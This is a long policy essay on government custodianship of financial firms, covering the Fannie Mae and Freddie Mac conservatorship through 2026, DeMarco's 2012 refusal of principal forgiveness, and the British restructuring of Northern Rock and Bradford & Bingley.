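The case for the sweep rests on the first row. A company with no savings would have to borrow the missing $7.1 billion from the Treasury to pay the Treasury, and the sweep ended this borrowing. The sweep also paid taxpayers for backing the companies when no private investor would have done so on similar terms.

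The case against the sweep is based on the other two rows, where the company keeps nothing from good years to cover a bad one. When the Treasury announced the sweep, it said openly that the change would speed up the companies' wind-down and that every dollar the companies earned would benefit taxpayers. In practice, the government received the profits of two working firms but neither closed them nor prepared them for release.

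The Treasury and FHFA stopped the cash payments in stages between 2019 and 2021, and the companies now keep what they earn. But each dollar Fannie Mae adds to its net worth also adds a dollar to what the Treasury can claim ahead of other shareholders if the company closes. Fannie Mae put that claim at $234.2 billion in June 2026, rising to $238.0 billion in September. Its net worth in June was $116.5 billion, about half the claim.

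The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman, who campaigns for the companies' release, wants the Treasury to treat the $300 billion it has received as full repayment of the $191 billion it invested (McAlinden, 2026, *Democrats could weaponize Fannie and Freddie in future, says Ackman*). Under the Treasury's terms with FHFA, dividends were a return on the investment and did not reduce it, just as interest does not reduce a loan. Ackman is therefore asking the Treasury to give up a claim it still holds, which it could do but has no obligation to.

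### Buying bonds to lower mortgage rates

On January 8, 2026, President Trump wrote on social media that he wanted his "Representatives" to buy $200 billion of mortgage bonds to lower rates. FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, said that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would be the buyers, according to Semafor's *Fannie, Freddie to buy US mortgage bonds, agency chief says* (2026).

Heavy buying is meant to raise the price of bonds, which lowers the return for the next buyer. Suppose a bond pays $5.50 a year and costs $100, a return of 5.5 percent. If its price rises to $102, the same $5.50 is a return of about 5.4 percent. Lenders sell most of their loans to be made into such bonds, so when investors accept a lower return, lenders can charge borrowers less and still sell the loans at a profit. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has used the same method on a larger scale. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's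 $200 Billion MBS Order Asserts New Power Over Markets* (2026) therefore said the order placed the White House in a role traditionally reserved for the central bank.

After the 2008 rescue, the government made the companies shrink their holdings of mortgage assets, because large holdings had added to their risk. The Treasury's agreement with FHFA capped these holdings, and FHFA set a much tighter limit for bonds. *From $40 billion to $225 billion*, an Associated Press report (Slodysko, 2026), revealed that FHFA had emailed the companies on January 12, four days after the president's post, to say that it was raising its own limit, effective immediately.

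| Limit for each company | Who set it | Before January 12, 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage bonds | FHFA | $40 billion | $225 billion |
| All mortgage assets, including loans | Treasury and FHFA, by agreement | $225 billion | $225 billion |

Slodysko calculated that the companies could now buy about $170 billion more than the president had ordered. FHFA did not answer when asked whether Trump or the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had been consulted. Pulte called the story "fake news" and wrote that FHFA had only given the companies legal flexibility. He added that the companies would not exceed $200 billion, a limit the email did not mention.

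The $170 billion figure is right for FHFA's limit, which rose by $370 billion for the two companies together. But the Treasury's cap covers loans as well as bonds, and the companies already held about $247 billion of mortgage assets in November 2025, according to *Three Questions on GSEs' $200 Billion Agency MBS Purchase Program* (2026), an analysis by the investment firm Loomis Sayles. That left room for about $203 billion, close to the sum Trump had named. To buy much more, the companies would have had to sell other mortgage assets or get the Treasury's cap raised, which the Treasury and FHFA can do without Congress.

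FHFA could lift its own limit by email because nobody else had to agree. In 2009 the Treasury needed contracts and FHFA's cooperation to run HAMP through the companies. By 2026 the president could dismiss FHFA's director at will, and the director also chaired both companies' boards. In the email, FHFA asked the companies to send it their plans but said they could start buying more before it approved anything.

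Bond buying can also be good business. National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae g-fee gains outweighed by loss provisions, valuations* reports that Fannie Mae's finance chief, Chryssa Halley, gave higher returns and support for the market as reasons for it. In the second quarter of 2026, the company earned $177 million more in net interest from its own holdings than a year earlier. But the email also told the companies to put "meaningful downward pressure" on rates. That policy works only if the purchases push up bond prices, which an ordinary investor tries to avoid when buying.

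The companies have bought much less than Trump ordered. Their combined holdings of mortgage bonds grew by $57.6 billion between the end of 2025 and the end of October 2026, according to the economist Tom Lawler's figures in McBride (2026), in *Lawler*. The companies must have bought more than that in total, because some bonds shrink every month as borrowers repay their loans. Holdings rose by $50.5 billion from January to April and then fell by $11.6 billion over the next four months, according to an earlier update from McBride. On September 18 Pulte announced that the companies were starting to buy "even more, large quantities", and their holdings grew by about $19 billion in September and October.

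The best measure of the effect is the spread, the gap between the return on mortgage bonds and the return on government bonds, because it leaves out most of the forces that move all interest rates together. Loomis Sayles reported that one common measure of the spread fell by about 0.07 percentage points the day after Trump's post. The firm expected the program to lower mortgage rates by around 0.25 points, which would save a borrower about $49 a month on a new 30-year loan of $300,000 at 6 percent instead of 6.25. Lawler found that by late September the spread was well above its level before the post.

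Mortgage rates rose as well. Loomis Sayles had expected the program to bring them down to between 5.75 and 6 percent, but the average 30-year rate was 6.49 percent at the end of June. *Fannie Mae posts strongest quarter in a year* (Once, 2026) reports that by October, Fannie Mae's economists were forecasting an average of 7.5 percent for 2027. Rates might have risen further without the purchases. The Federal Reserve was also reducing its holdings of mortgage bonds, by roughly $200 billion over the year on Loomis Sayles' estimate, so even the full program would have done little more than offset this. The evidence suggests that the announcement had a brief effect, but there is little sign of a lasting one.

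Meanwhile, the companies became more exposed to rising interest rates, which reduce the value of existing fixed-rate bonds because new bonds pay more. Fannie Mae estimated in December 2025 that a half-point rise would cost it $223 million. By June 2026 its estimate was $1.5 billion. The company attributes the increase to a broader change of strategy that included buying long-term government bonds, so the president's order explains at most part of it. Lawler judged that the companies had done well not to buy as fast as Trump wanted, because mortgage bonds had since lost value relative to government bonds.

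### Power over borrowers and suppliers

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also have influence because lenders need to sell loans to them, so most lenders will require of their customers whatever the two companies require of a loan. In 2023, under President Biden, FHFA changed how the companies' fees vary with a borrower's credit score and down payment. Conservative critics said the change made careful borrowers subsidize riskier ones. Ackman went further, claiming that people received better terms because of their skin color, but McAlinden notes that the policies were not centered on race.

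Suppliers depend on the companies in a similar way. In April 2026 Fannie Mae changed its rules to accept two new credit scores besides the one it had long used. An executive at a large lender told *Mortgage Professional America* that a borrower might score 642 on the old measure and 708 on a new one, a difference large enough to save the borrower thousands of dollars in fees. Such a change can move a lot of business from one scoring firm to another.

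At a housing conference on November 7, 2025, Pulte said that big technology companies were offering Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac equity in exchange for partnerships. The two were considering it, he said, "because of how much power Fannie and Freddie have over the whole ecosystem", according to Bloomberg Law's *FHFA's Pulte Says Fannie, Freddie Eyeing Stakes in Tech Firms* (2025). It is unclear whether any deal followed.

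Such stakes could make money for the companies and in that sense help them recover. They would also create a conflict of interest, because the companies would be choosing between suppliers while owning part of one of them, and the official responsible for checking that choice also chairs their boards. Internal checks may not be strong enough to make up for this. Slodysko reported that Pulte had presided over the firing of ethics officials at Fannie Mae who were investigating him and his allies.

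### How the plans to sell shares stalled

In 2008, officials described the custody as temporary, but neither the law nor the order that began it set an end date. Fannie Mae still tells investors that its conservatorship "has no specified termination date".

In 2025 President Trump hinted at a public sale of shares in a new holding company, the Great American Mortgage Corporation, which would own both firms. McAlinden reports that the firms would have stayed in partial conservatorship, so the plan would have brought in private money while the government kept control. Ackman called the structure unworkable. He wants the Treasury to declare its investment repaid and let the existing shares trade on a major exchange.

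The plan lost momentum in 2026. In early June, Trump said the companies were worth $1 trillion together. Their shares jumped and then fell back, and an analyst at the investment bank KBW valued the companies at $200 billion to $250 billion, according to The Real Deal's *Trump claims Fannie, Freddie are worth combined $1T* (2026). If the government believes the companies are worth four times what the market would pay, it has a reason to wait.

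That same month, Trump chose Pulte to also serve as acting director of national intelligence from June 30, while saying that a share sale was still possible (Wolak, 2026, *Trump says Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac IPO still on the table*). Analysts quoted in *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions* (Martinez, 2026) expected the second job to cause further delay. By September, KBW's analyst thought time was running short for a sale in 2027 as attention moved to the 2028 election (Finkelstein, 2026, *GSEs' futures to remain uncertain, possibly for years*).

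Mueller reported that Bessent said in October he imagined the administration would deal with the companies' ownership "the next year, the year after." By mid-November, Pascus (2026) treated the privatization effort as a failure and linked it to both Trump and Pulte in *How the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Privatization Fell Apart*.

### Why the custody continues

Congress has never agreed on what should replace the two companies. In 2014 the Senate Banking Committee approved a bill to close them and set up a new system, but the full Senate never voted on it. Because of this deadlock, the United States still relies on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. FHFA and the Treasury could release them from custody under existing law, so the deadlock does not explain why they are still held. The share sale that Trump floated and Ackman's alternative both depend on this power to release them.

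The companies' lack of capital is a more serious obstacle. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses before anyone else has to pay, and a company released with too little might soon need another rescue. On the strictest of FHFA's measures, Fannie Mae needed $194 billion of capital in June 2026, but its capital was negative $14 billion, leaving it $208 billion short. At its 2025 rate of profit, it would need more than 14 years to close the gap.

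But much of the shortfall comes from the government's own terms. FHFA's measure excludes the Treasury's $120.8 billion of senior shares because it counts preferred shares as capital only if they are permanent and the company never has to make up a skipped dividend. The Treasury could cut the shortfall to about $87 billion, or six years of profit, by exchanging its senior shares for ordinary shares of the same stated value, and the company could raise some of the rest by selling new shares. The Treasury would lose its right to be paid before other shareholders, and those shareholders would own a smaller part of the company. New investors are unlikely to buy in until the Treasury settles its claim, which now exceeds the company's entire worth on paper.

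Officials also have reason to fear that release would raise mortgage rates. Investors accept a low return on the companies' bonds partly because they assume that the government stands behind them. The Treasury still promises Fannie Mae up to $113.9 billion if its net worth falls below zero. If release made investors doubt this support, they would demand a higher return, and new borrowers would pay higher mortgage rates. Ackman thinks the spread would instead narrow, because investors would no longer worry about how the next administration might use the companies. Nobody can test either prediction in advance, and an error would quickly affect the cost of buying a home. An administration that ordered $200 billion of bond purchases to lower rates would probably be reluctant to take that risk while rates are rising.

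The companies' usefulness to the government is harder to weigh as a reason for keeping them, because no official cites it. Money is a weaker motive than it once was. The sweep has stopped, and the Treasury would still receive the payroll-tax charge after a release because the charge is set by law. But the government would lose control of the companies. A president could no longer order them to buy bonds, and FHFA could regulate their fees but no longer set them as conservator.

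Ackman's argument for release depends on this. He told CNBC that a future Democratic administration could use the companies in ways that would threaten Republicans, so Trump should let them go before 2028. That argument gives a president a reason to keep the companies until the end of his term and then release them. Trump's administration has so far kept them, which fits this reasoning, but the capital shortfall and the fear of higher rates would be enough to cause the same delay.

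FHFA and the Treasury face no deadline for deciding between these considerations. To end the custody, they would have to settle the government's claim, choose a level of capital and accept the blame if rates rose. They can continue it without doing anything, and the companies are profitable enough to make waiting easy. Fannie Mae's profit for July to September 2026 was $4.2 billion, the highest in a year, according to Once.

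## Can a custodian refuse a use the government wants?

A custodian can refuse. On July 31, 2012, FHFA's acting director, Edward DeMarco, rejected the Treasury's request that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac forgive part of what some borrowers owed. The Obama administration had pressed him for months and offered to pay much of the cost.

### What the Treasury offered

The request concerned "underwater" borrowers, who owed more than their homes were worth. At the end of 2011, about 4.6 million of them had loans backed by the two companies, according to FHFA's *Review of Options Available for Underwater Borrowers and Principal Forgiveness*. Standard HAMP could defer part of a borrower's debt but did not require anyone to forgive it. In 2010 the Treasury added a version, the Principal Reduction Alternative, for people who owed more than 115 percent of their home's value. It aimed for the same monthly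 payment, but the servicer's first step was to forgive some of the debt. A third of that amount was forgiven each year for three years if the borrower kept paying.

DeMarco had already rejected debt forgiveness once. In his January 20 letter to Congressman Cummings, he wrote that deferring debt cost taxpayers slightly less than forgiving it. Reducing every underwater loan to the value of the home would cost almost $100 billion, and he thought such spending needed an act of Congress, but he said FHFA would reconsider if other funds became available. According to the Center for American Progress, the Treasury offered funds later that month by tripling its payments to investors who forgave debt and extending them to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for the first time.

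The payment depended on how far the loan exceeded the value of the house. Suppose a borrower owes $160,000 on a house worth $100,000, and the company forgives $45,000 to bring the debt down to 115 percent of the value. The Treasury would pay 30 cents for each dollar forgiven until the debt reached 140 percent of the value, and 45 cents for each dollar from there to 115 percent. That comes to $6,000 plus $11,250, or $17,250. If the borrower had been more than six months behind during the past year, the Treasury would pay only 18 cents for each dollar, or $8,100.

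### How the companies could gain while taxpayers lost

In April 2012 DeMarco announced that, with the new payments, forgiveness would now reduce the companies' losses by $1.7 billion, New Hampshire Public Radio reported. But the Treasury would have to pay the companies about $3.8 billion to achieve this, according to HousingWire, leaving taxpayers $2.1 billion worse off.

The $160,000 loan shows how this can happen. Suppose that by forgiving the $45,000 instead of deferring it, the company gives up $20,000 in expected repayments but saves $8,000 because the borrower is less likely to default. Without a subsidy it loses $12,000, but with $17,250 from the Treasury it gains $5,250. Taxpayers fund the subsidy and also cover the company's losses, so their result is the company's $5,250 gain minus the $17,250 subsidy, which is still a $12,000 loss. The subsidy only moves public money from the Treasury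 to the company, so taxpayers gain only if forgiveness saves more by preventing defaults than it gives up in repayments.

To find out whether it would, FHFA ran the companies' loans through the net present value model that the Treasury had built for HAMP. The table gives the results in billions of dollars, compared with standard HAMP.

| Who takes part | Borrowers | Companies' gain | Treasury subsidy | Taxpayers' gain |
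|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone eligible, if housing took 45 to 60 percent of late borrowers' incomes | 497,000 | 3.1 | 3.1 | About 0 |
| Everyone eligible, if late borrowers resembled past HAMP applicants | 497,000 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Half of them, on the same assumption as the row above | 248,000 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| A quarter of them | 124,000 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 15 percent of them | 74,000 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

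DeMarco relied on the last three rows. His letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee (FHFA 2012) put the best case at a taxpayer gain of $100 million to $500 million, with an expected 74,000 to 248,000 borrowers taking part. Not all of them would have had debt forgiven, since some would have done better under standard HAMP.

He weighed this gain against $70 million to $90 million in set-up costs at the two companies. Those costs would have used up most of a $100 million gain but less than a fifth of a $500 million one. The work would also have taken a year or more, and over a thousand servicers would have had their own costs.

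He also questioned the source of the gain. In the row showing $1 billion, about $825 million came from borrowers who had paid nothing for more than a year. In FHFA's experience, modifications seldom succeeded so late. When FHFA excluded these borrowers, the taxpayers' gain fell to about $100 million, even if everyone else took part.

The most disputed cost was forgiving debt for people who could afford their loans. About 1.4 million borrowers were far enough underwater to qualify but were still paying on time, and some of them might claim hardship or skip two payments to have debt forgiven. FHFA assumed that these borrowers would otherwise have kept paying, so it treated the whole forgiven amount as a loss, averaging $26,000 or $54,000 a loan depending on which loans it counted. Dividing the gains by these losses shows that 3,000 to 19,000 such borrowers, at most 1.3 percent of the 1.4 million,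 would have erased the gains. The low figure is for a gain of $100 million, and erasing a gain of $500 million would have taken at least 9,000 borrowers.

DeMarco's last objection was that investors might see mortgage contracts as less secure and demand higher interest rates. He gave no estimate and told reporters that such effects were "not readily measurable", according to eHousingPlus' *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac won't be allowed to reduce loan balances* (2012), a reprint of a Washington Post report.

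### The Treasury's reply

Timothy Geithner, the Treasury secretary, answered the same day. Mortgage News Daily's *Tensions Escalate as DeMarco, Geithner Argue Merits of Principal Reduction* reports that he did not think the refusal was "the best decision for the country" and called FHFA's numbers selective. By FHFA's own analysis, he wrote, the program could help up to half a million homeowners, save the companies $3.6 billion and save taxpayers as much as $1 billion (second row of the table). Geithner had thought differently in late 2009, when he told a congressional oversight panel that starting with debt forgiveness would have been "dramatically more expensive" for taxpayers.

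Both sides were therefore using the same model and largely the same results. The Treasury assumed that every eligible borrower would take part, whereas FHFA assumed 15 to 50 percent. FHFA had better evidence here, since only about 15 percent of borrowers who fell two payments behind got a permanent modification within two years, and 25 to 30 percent of a group more like those who would qualify got one within a year. But low participation only shrinks the gain. It cannot turn a gain into a loss unless the gain becomes smaller than the set-up costs, which the Treasury had offered to pay. (DeMarco replied that taxpayers would still be paying them.)

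The assumption about incomes mattered more, because it determined whether there was any gain at all. FHFA did not have borrowers' current incomes and had to estimate them. Taxpayers would gain $1 billion under one estimate and nothing under the other. DeMarco treated this difference as a reason for caution, while Geithner quoted the favorable result.

Neither side had much evidence that fit the question of whether borrowers would default deliberately to get their debts reduced. Michael Stegman, a Treasury adviser, argued that they would be risking their credit records, and possibly perjury charges, for a benefit they might not get. He also offered to add an asset test or another hardship screen, according to Swanson's *The Pros and Cons of Principal Reduction*. Iowa's attorney general, Tom Miller, pointed to 82,000 cases in which big servicers had reduced debts under a legal settlement. "There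 haven't been these defaults," he told reporters, according to American Banker. FHFA answered that the banks had chosen borrowers by undisclosed criteria, while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have to publish their rules nationally. Because of that difference, the banks' experience does not show that a national program would have been safe, but it does suggest that forgiveness alone was not enough to set off a wave of defaults.

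Stegman also asked why private lenders forgave debt if it was bad business. DeMarco had partly answered this in January. Some of those lenders had bought the loans at a discount, so they could forgive debt and still profit. Many of the companies' underwater loans carried mortgage insurance or a second loan from another lender, so the insurers and other lenders would have received a large share of the benefit.

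The Treasury and FHFA had conflicting evidence on whether forgiveness prevents defaults when the monthly payment stays the same. The Treasury cited an analysis of HAMP loans in which borrowers with forgiven debt defaulted less often in the first six months. FHFA had contrary figures from Fannie Mae. A year after a HAMP modification, between 72 and 76 percent of borrowers were up to date, whether they owed less than 80 percent of their home's value or more than 190 percent. The size of the payment cut predicted who would default again much better, as it did across HAMP as a whole.

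The later comparison of borrowers near HAMP's eligibility cutoffs also found that forgiveness had no significant effect on default. FHFA's calculation had kept the Treasury model's assumption that forgiveness would reduce default. If that assumption was wrong, even DeMarco's best case overstated the program's benefits. Judged only by cost to taxpayers, his refusal was probably right.

Geithner also wanted to count the benefit of repairing the housing market, which the results for the companies and for taxpayers left out. But standard HAMP already offered the same monthly payment, so any extra benefit to the market had to come from fewer defaults or from households feeling less burdened by debt.

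### Whose gain should a conservator count?

DeMarco refused because he counted the gain to taxpayers. On the companies' finances alone, he should have accepted, since they gained in every row of the table. FHFA argued that taxpayers were supplying the companies' capital, so its duty to preserve the companies' assets was a duty to minimize taxpayers' losses. The homeowner provision's test of value to the taxpayer supported this reading. The same reasoning fits the profit sweep that DeMarco agreed to a few weeks later, which favored the Treasury over the companies.

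DeMarco did not apply the taxpayer test everywhere. FHFA let the companies work with state housing agencies that paid down borrowers' debts with money from the Hardest Hit Fund, which was also federal rescue money. He defended this by saying that the agencies paid the companies in full, and that the programs were small and screened applicants.

Critics thought minimizing direct losses was too small an aim for an agency created in a national crisis. The journalist Matt Yglesias argued that this could not have been Congress's purpose in creating FHFA and putting the companies into conservatorship. The economist Paul Krugman called for DeMarco's dismissal. *Are Fannie and Freddie on your side?* (Sterngold, 2012) reports that Laurie Goodman, a housing analyst, said DeMarco's narrow reading of his mandate had left housing policy "frozen in place". She expected a stronger economy to repay any cost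 to taxpayers in the long run.

A Cato Institute commentary answered Yglesias. Its writer, who had drafted the conservatorship section of the 2008 law with one colleague while on the Senate Banking Committee staff, said the purpose was to nurse the companies back to health. The writer argued that the section provides for making the companies sound and preserving their assets, but not for "freebies" for underwater borrowers, and that a broad statement of purpose elsewhere in the law could not add what the section left out.

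The drafter is right about that section, but FHFA also had to follow the homeowner provision, which expressly allows debt reduction. The drafter's reading also doesn't support a refusal, because a conservator trying to restore the companies' finances would have had good reason to take the Treasury's money. Yglesias is right that Congress wanted FHFA to help homeowners, but that doesn't establish that FHFA should have accepted. Congress also told the agency to weigh the cost to taxpayers, and FHFA's figures left unclear whether that cost would exceed the benefit.

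So the law allowed either answer. In *Collins*, the Supreme Court later read it to let FHFA put the public's interests ahead of the companies'. That reading would have allowed DeMarco to approve the program but not required him to. A broad mandate makes it easier for a government to repurpose a firm if the custodian agrees, but it can also give an unwilling custodian grounds to refuse.

### Why DeMarco could hold out

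DeMarco could cite duties that Congress had written, so he could present his refusal as obedience to the law. He could also show his calculations, because on the day he refused FHFA published its letter, its analysis, a technical appendix and separate studies by both companies, as his *Statement by Edward J. DeMarco* (2012) records. These documents gave his opponents their best material. Cummings used FHFA's figures to call the decision "incomprehensible", according to the House Oversight Committee Democrats. But because FHFA had used the Treasury's model, the Treasury had to argue about assumptions and could not easily dismiss the whole analysis.

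The Treasury also could not give FHFA orders, so it needed the agency's consent to apply the new version of HAMP to the companies' loans. Geithner acknowledged in his letter that DeMarco had the right to refuse. The companies' boards were unlikely to press DeMarco to agree. Someone who had worked closely with them told Sterngold that they had decided "they don't do social policy".

The remaining option was to replace him. By early August more than 117,000 people had signed a petition for his removal, but the housing secretary, Shaun Donovan, said that the president had no authority to fire him. Mark Calabria, a former Senate staff member then at the Cato Institute, agreed that the president could remove the agency's head only for cause. The Supreme Court later held in *Collins* that this protection did not cover an acting director, so Obama could have removed DeMarco from that role at will,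 though the belief that he couldn't may have helped DeMarco.

Finding a successor was harder. According to Calabria, the president could have chosen only another of FHFA's deputy directors as acting head, and it was unclear that any of them would have decided differently. A permanent director needed the Senate's approval. Obama had nominated Joseph Smith, North Carolina's banking commissioner, in 2010, but Smith withdrew when it became clear he would not be confirmed. Republicans also had reason to keep DeMarco. Two of their leaders on the House Oversight Committee, Darrell Issa and Patrick McHenry, had written to support his independence and his duty to preserve the companies' assets. According to Orrick (2013), House Democrats were still urging Obama to nominate a replacement in February 2013, and cited DeMarco's refusal among their reasons.

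Of these conditions, the political ones probably did the most to keep DeMarco in office, while the mandate and the published figures made his position defensible. The political conditions were gone by 2026, when FHFA had a director chosen by President Trump and quickly cleared the way for the president's bond purchases.

### The program that came four years later

Replacing the custodian did not by itself produce the use the government wanted. Mel Watt, the first FHFA director confirmed by the Senate, took office on January 6, 2014. Many supporters of debt forgiveness expected him to approve it, but he waited more than two years to do so. In the meantime he continued to rely on loan modifications and refinancing, which American Banker reported disappointed those supporters.

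On April 14, 2016, FHFA (2016) announced a one-time program of debt forgiveness. Borrowers had to live in the home, owe no more than $250,000, and owe more than 115 percent of the home's value. They also had to have been at least 90 days behind on payments on March 1. Because that date had already passed, nobody could qualify by stopping payments after hearing about the program, which was the danger DeMarco had stressed. FHFA could have used a past date in 2012 too, although it would have excluded people who got into real difficulty afterward.

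Watt based the program on the duty to maximize assistance for homeowners, and he had promised to approve a program only if it was a "win-win" for borrowers and the companies. His test considered the companies' finances instead of the total cost to taxpayers, which DeMarco had used. But like DeMarco, Watt accepted that helping borrowers was not enough by itself.

The program was small. FHFA first estimated that 33,000 borrowers would be eligible and lowered this to just over 30,000 by July. Goodman and two colleagues at the Urban Institute, a research organization, forecast that 3,155 borrowers would benefit if participation matched that of an existing modification program, or 6,310 if it was twice as high, according to DS News. In 2012, by comparison, FHFA had expected 63,000 to 210,000 borrowers to have debt forgiven under the Treasury's proposal.

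Most of the difference came from the housing market's recovery. FHFA reported that the number of underwater borrowers with loans from the two companies had fallen by more than 80 percent in four years. Watt predicted that some people would call the program "too small and too late" and others would call it too large and unnecessary.

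## Have custodians restarted firms that had stopped or were closing?

Governments have several times restarted a firm that had stopped or was closing, but the British government kept one failed bank closed to new lending for 13 years despite appeals from its borrowers. Reversing a closure is harder than redirecting a firm that never stopped working, as FHFA did with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, because the custodian has to go back on an announced decision and find the money to start again.

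The most useful comparison is between two British mortgage banks, Northern Rock and Bradford & Bingley. The British government took over both in 2008 and at first had them run down their loans, but later had only Northern Rock return to the mortgage market. Governments took control of a German gas company and the American coal mines because the owner or the workers had halted the business or were about to.

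### Northern Rock: from shrinking to lending

Northern Rock was the UK's fifth-largest mortgage lender, with more than £100 billion in assets. It raised over 70 percent of its funds from other banks and investors, compared with around half for the average British bank. Those lenders cut their funding in August 2007, and on September 14 Northern Rock announced that it had emergency support from the Bank of England. Customers queued outside its branches and withdrew £4.6 billion within days, according to the UK National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). The Treasury guaranteed the deposits and spent months looking for a private buyer. It judged the two final bids a poor deal for taxpayers and nationalised the bank on February 22, 2008.

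As custodian, the Treasury said it would let Northern Rock operate commercially and at arm's length. But it kept the power to set the bank's main objectives by approving its business plan, and the plan it approved in March 2008 was to shrink. The bank owed the state more than £25 billion. When borrowers' introductory interest rates ran out, Northern Rock would steer them to other lenders, which would pay off the old mortgages, and it would use that money to repay the state. The plan would cut the bank's assets from £109 billion in 2007 to £51 billion in 2011, and its staff by more than a third.

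Northern Rock kept lending, but the plan cut new mortgages from £30 billion in 2007 to about £5 billion a year. That was enough to maintain its ties with the brokers who sold its loans and to make the bank worth something to a future buyer. In 2008 it lent only £2.9 billion.

By December 2008 Northern Rock had repaid £11.3 billion of its debt, against a target of £8.3 billion. But the borrowers who left for other lenders were mostly the safer ones. About 30 percent of the remaining loans were "Together" mortgages, which had let people borrow up to 125 percent of a home's value, and these accounted for about 75 percent of the bank's repossessions. The bank lost £1.4 billion in 2008 as house prices fell. It would have needed £4.5 billion to £6 billion of new capital to carry on in its original form.

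Mortgage lending was also falling across the country, and the Bank of England told the Treasury it was worried about the effect of shrinking Northern Rock. In January 2009 Northern Rock said it would slow the departure of its customers. The next month the chancellor, Britain's finance minister, announced that Northern Rock would make up to £14 billion of new loans in 2009 and 2010. The Treasury could drop the goal of shrinking the bank by approving a new plan, because it had set that goal by approving an earlier one.

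The National Audit Office's *The creation and sale of Northern Rock plc* (2012) sets out the options that the Treasury had considered by then.

| Option | Estimated cost to taxpayers | Effect on lending |
|---|---|---|
| Add capital and keep the whole bank going | Ruled out as poor value | Existing plan continues |
| Sell the deposits and branches, wind down the mortgages | £1.7 billion | Depends on what the buyer does with the deposits |
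| Split off a small new bank, wind down the other mortgages | £1.8 billion | New bank can lend |

The Treasury didn't treat the £100 million difference between the last two options as decisive, because both estimates were so uncertain. It chose the split because a bank it owned could support lending in the wider economy, but it never estimated the size of that benefit. It also didn't know why lending had fallen. If other banks were refusing good borrowers, Northern Rock could lend to them, but if demand for loans had fallen, it would mostly take customers from its competitors.

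The Treasury relied on estimates from business plans written by Northern Rock's managers, who favored the split and had good reason to want the firm to keep going. The managers assumed that only 0.02 percent of the new lending would go bad, which the Treasury's advisers thought might be too low. The Treasury was dealing with a banking crisis at the time and lacked the staff to challenge such details. It asked for a less ambitious plan in mid-2009 but never formally reconsidered the split, even though preparations took nearly a year.

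The Treasury needed the European Commission's approval, which European Union state aid rules require for public support that might give a firm an unfair advantage over competitors. In May 2009 the Commission widened its investigation because it strongly doubted that the plan complied with those rules. It approved the plan in October, after the Treasury agreed to limit the new bank's lending and how competitively it could price its loans. The Treasury also had to lift the deposit guarantees in 2010 and sell at least half of the new bank by the end of 2013.

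On January 1, 2010, the government split Northern Rock in two, restarting one part and closing the other to new lending. The new bank, Northern Rock plc, received £21 billion of deposits, £10 billion of the best mortgages and £11 billion in cash, and the Treasury put in £1.4 billion of capital. The remaining £54 billion of mortgages stayed in a second state-owned company, Northern Rock (Asset Management), or NRAM.

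Northern Rock plc lent a total of £9.1 billion in 2010 and 2011, well short of its £15 billion target. It even lent slightly less than the 2008 plan to shrink the bank had allowed, which was about £10 billion over two years. After repayments, its lending was £3.7 billion, which made up 22 percent of all net mortgage lending in the UK because the market was so weak. But NRAM's customers were paying off their loans at the same time, and together the two companies collected £5.6 billion more from mortgage borrowers than they lent.

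Low interest rates made the new bank unprofitable. It had to pay savers enough to keep their deposits, while most of the cash it had not lent earned 0.5 percent at the Bank of England. It lost £248 million of its capital in two years. The Treasury sold it to Virgin Money at the end of 2011 for between £863 million and £977 million, depending on later payments. The auditors put the total loss to taxpayers at about £480 million.

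The National Audit Office still thought the split was reasonable, because no alternative was likely to have worked out much better. Selling the deposits would also have produced a loss, and the Treasury would have had to borrow about £21 billion to hand over to the buyer with them. The Bank of England later concluded that banks' reluctance to lend had probably been the main cause of the slump, so some of Northern Rock's loans may well have gone to people other lenders would have turned away. But as a way to revive the mortgage market, the restart was too small to offset the closure happening at the same time.

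### Bradford & Bingley: a bank that stayed shut

Bradford & Bingley, a mortgage bank that lent heavily to landlords, also ran out of affordable funding during the credit crunch. By the time it failed in September 2008, the Treasury had a law that let it take over or transfer a bank quickly. The Treasury moved the branches and savings accounts to Abbey National, part of the Spanish group Santander, for £400 million more than the deposits' cash value. According to a Bank of England statement, the Treasury kept mainly the mortgages, some personal loans, the headquarters and some of the staff.

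The custodian had to wind down this remainder and recover the cost of the rescue. The UK formally notified the European Commission of its rescue measures on September 30, and the Commission approved them within 24 hours as support for an orderly winding down (European Commission, 2008). The Commission approved a full liquidation plan on January 25, 2010. City A.M.'s *Bradford & Bingley liquidation cleared by European Union* reported that the liquidation was expected to last more than ten years.

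The European Commission saw little threat to competition from government support for Bradford & Bingley because the bank had stopped everything except serving its existing customers, according to Mortgage Solutions' *EC approves B&B liquidation plans* (2010). If the government had let the bank lend again, it would have weakened the case for approving that support.

In 2010 the government put Bradford & Bingley and NRAM under one state-owned holding company, UK Asset Resolution (UKAR). Its job was to sell or collect the firms' loans in a way that protected taxpayers, promoted competition and treated customers fairly. Under the state-aid agreement, neither firm could offer new mortgage deals, even to existing customers.

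This ban hurt borrowers because of how British mortgages work. A borrower typically gets a low rate for two or five years and then moves to the lender's standard variable rate, which is usually higher and can change at any time. Most people avoid it by taking another short deal, often from the same lender. Customers of a closed lender had to get one from another lender, and new rules in 2014 made lenders check more strictly whether applicants could afford a loan. After that, someone who had paid an expensive mortgage on time for years could fail the check for a cheaper one.

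People in this position became known as mortgage prisoners. About 195,000 households had mortgages that had ended up with inactive or unregulated lenders in June 2021, according to *Releasing the mortgage prisoners* (Scanlon, Pannell and colleagues, 2023), a London School of Economics report. Many of these households would have gained little by switching, or could have switched if they had tried. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates lenders, counted about 47,000 who were up to date with payments, unable to switch and likely to benefit from switching, according to Hansard's *Financial Conduct Authority Mortgage Review* (2021). Both figures include former customers of lenders other than Bradford & Bingley and Northern Rock.

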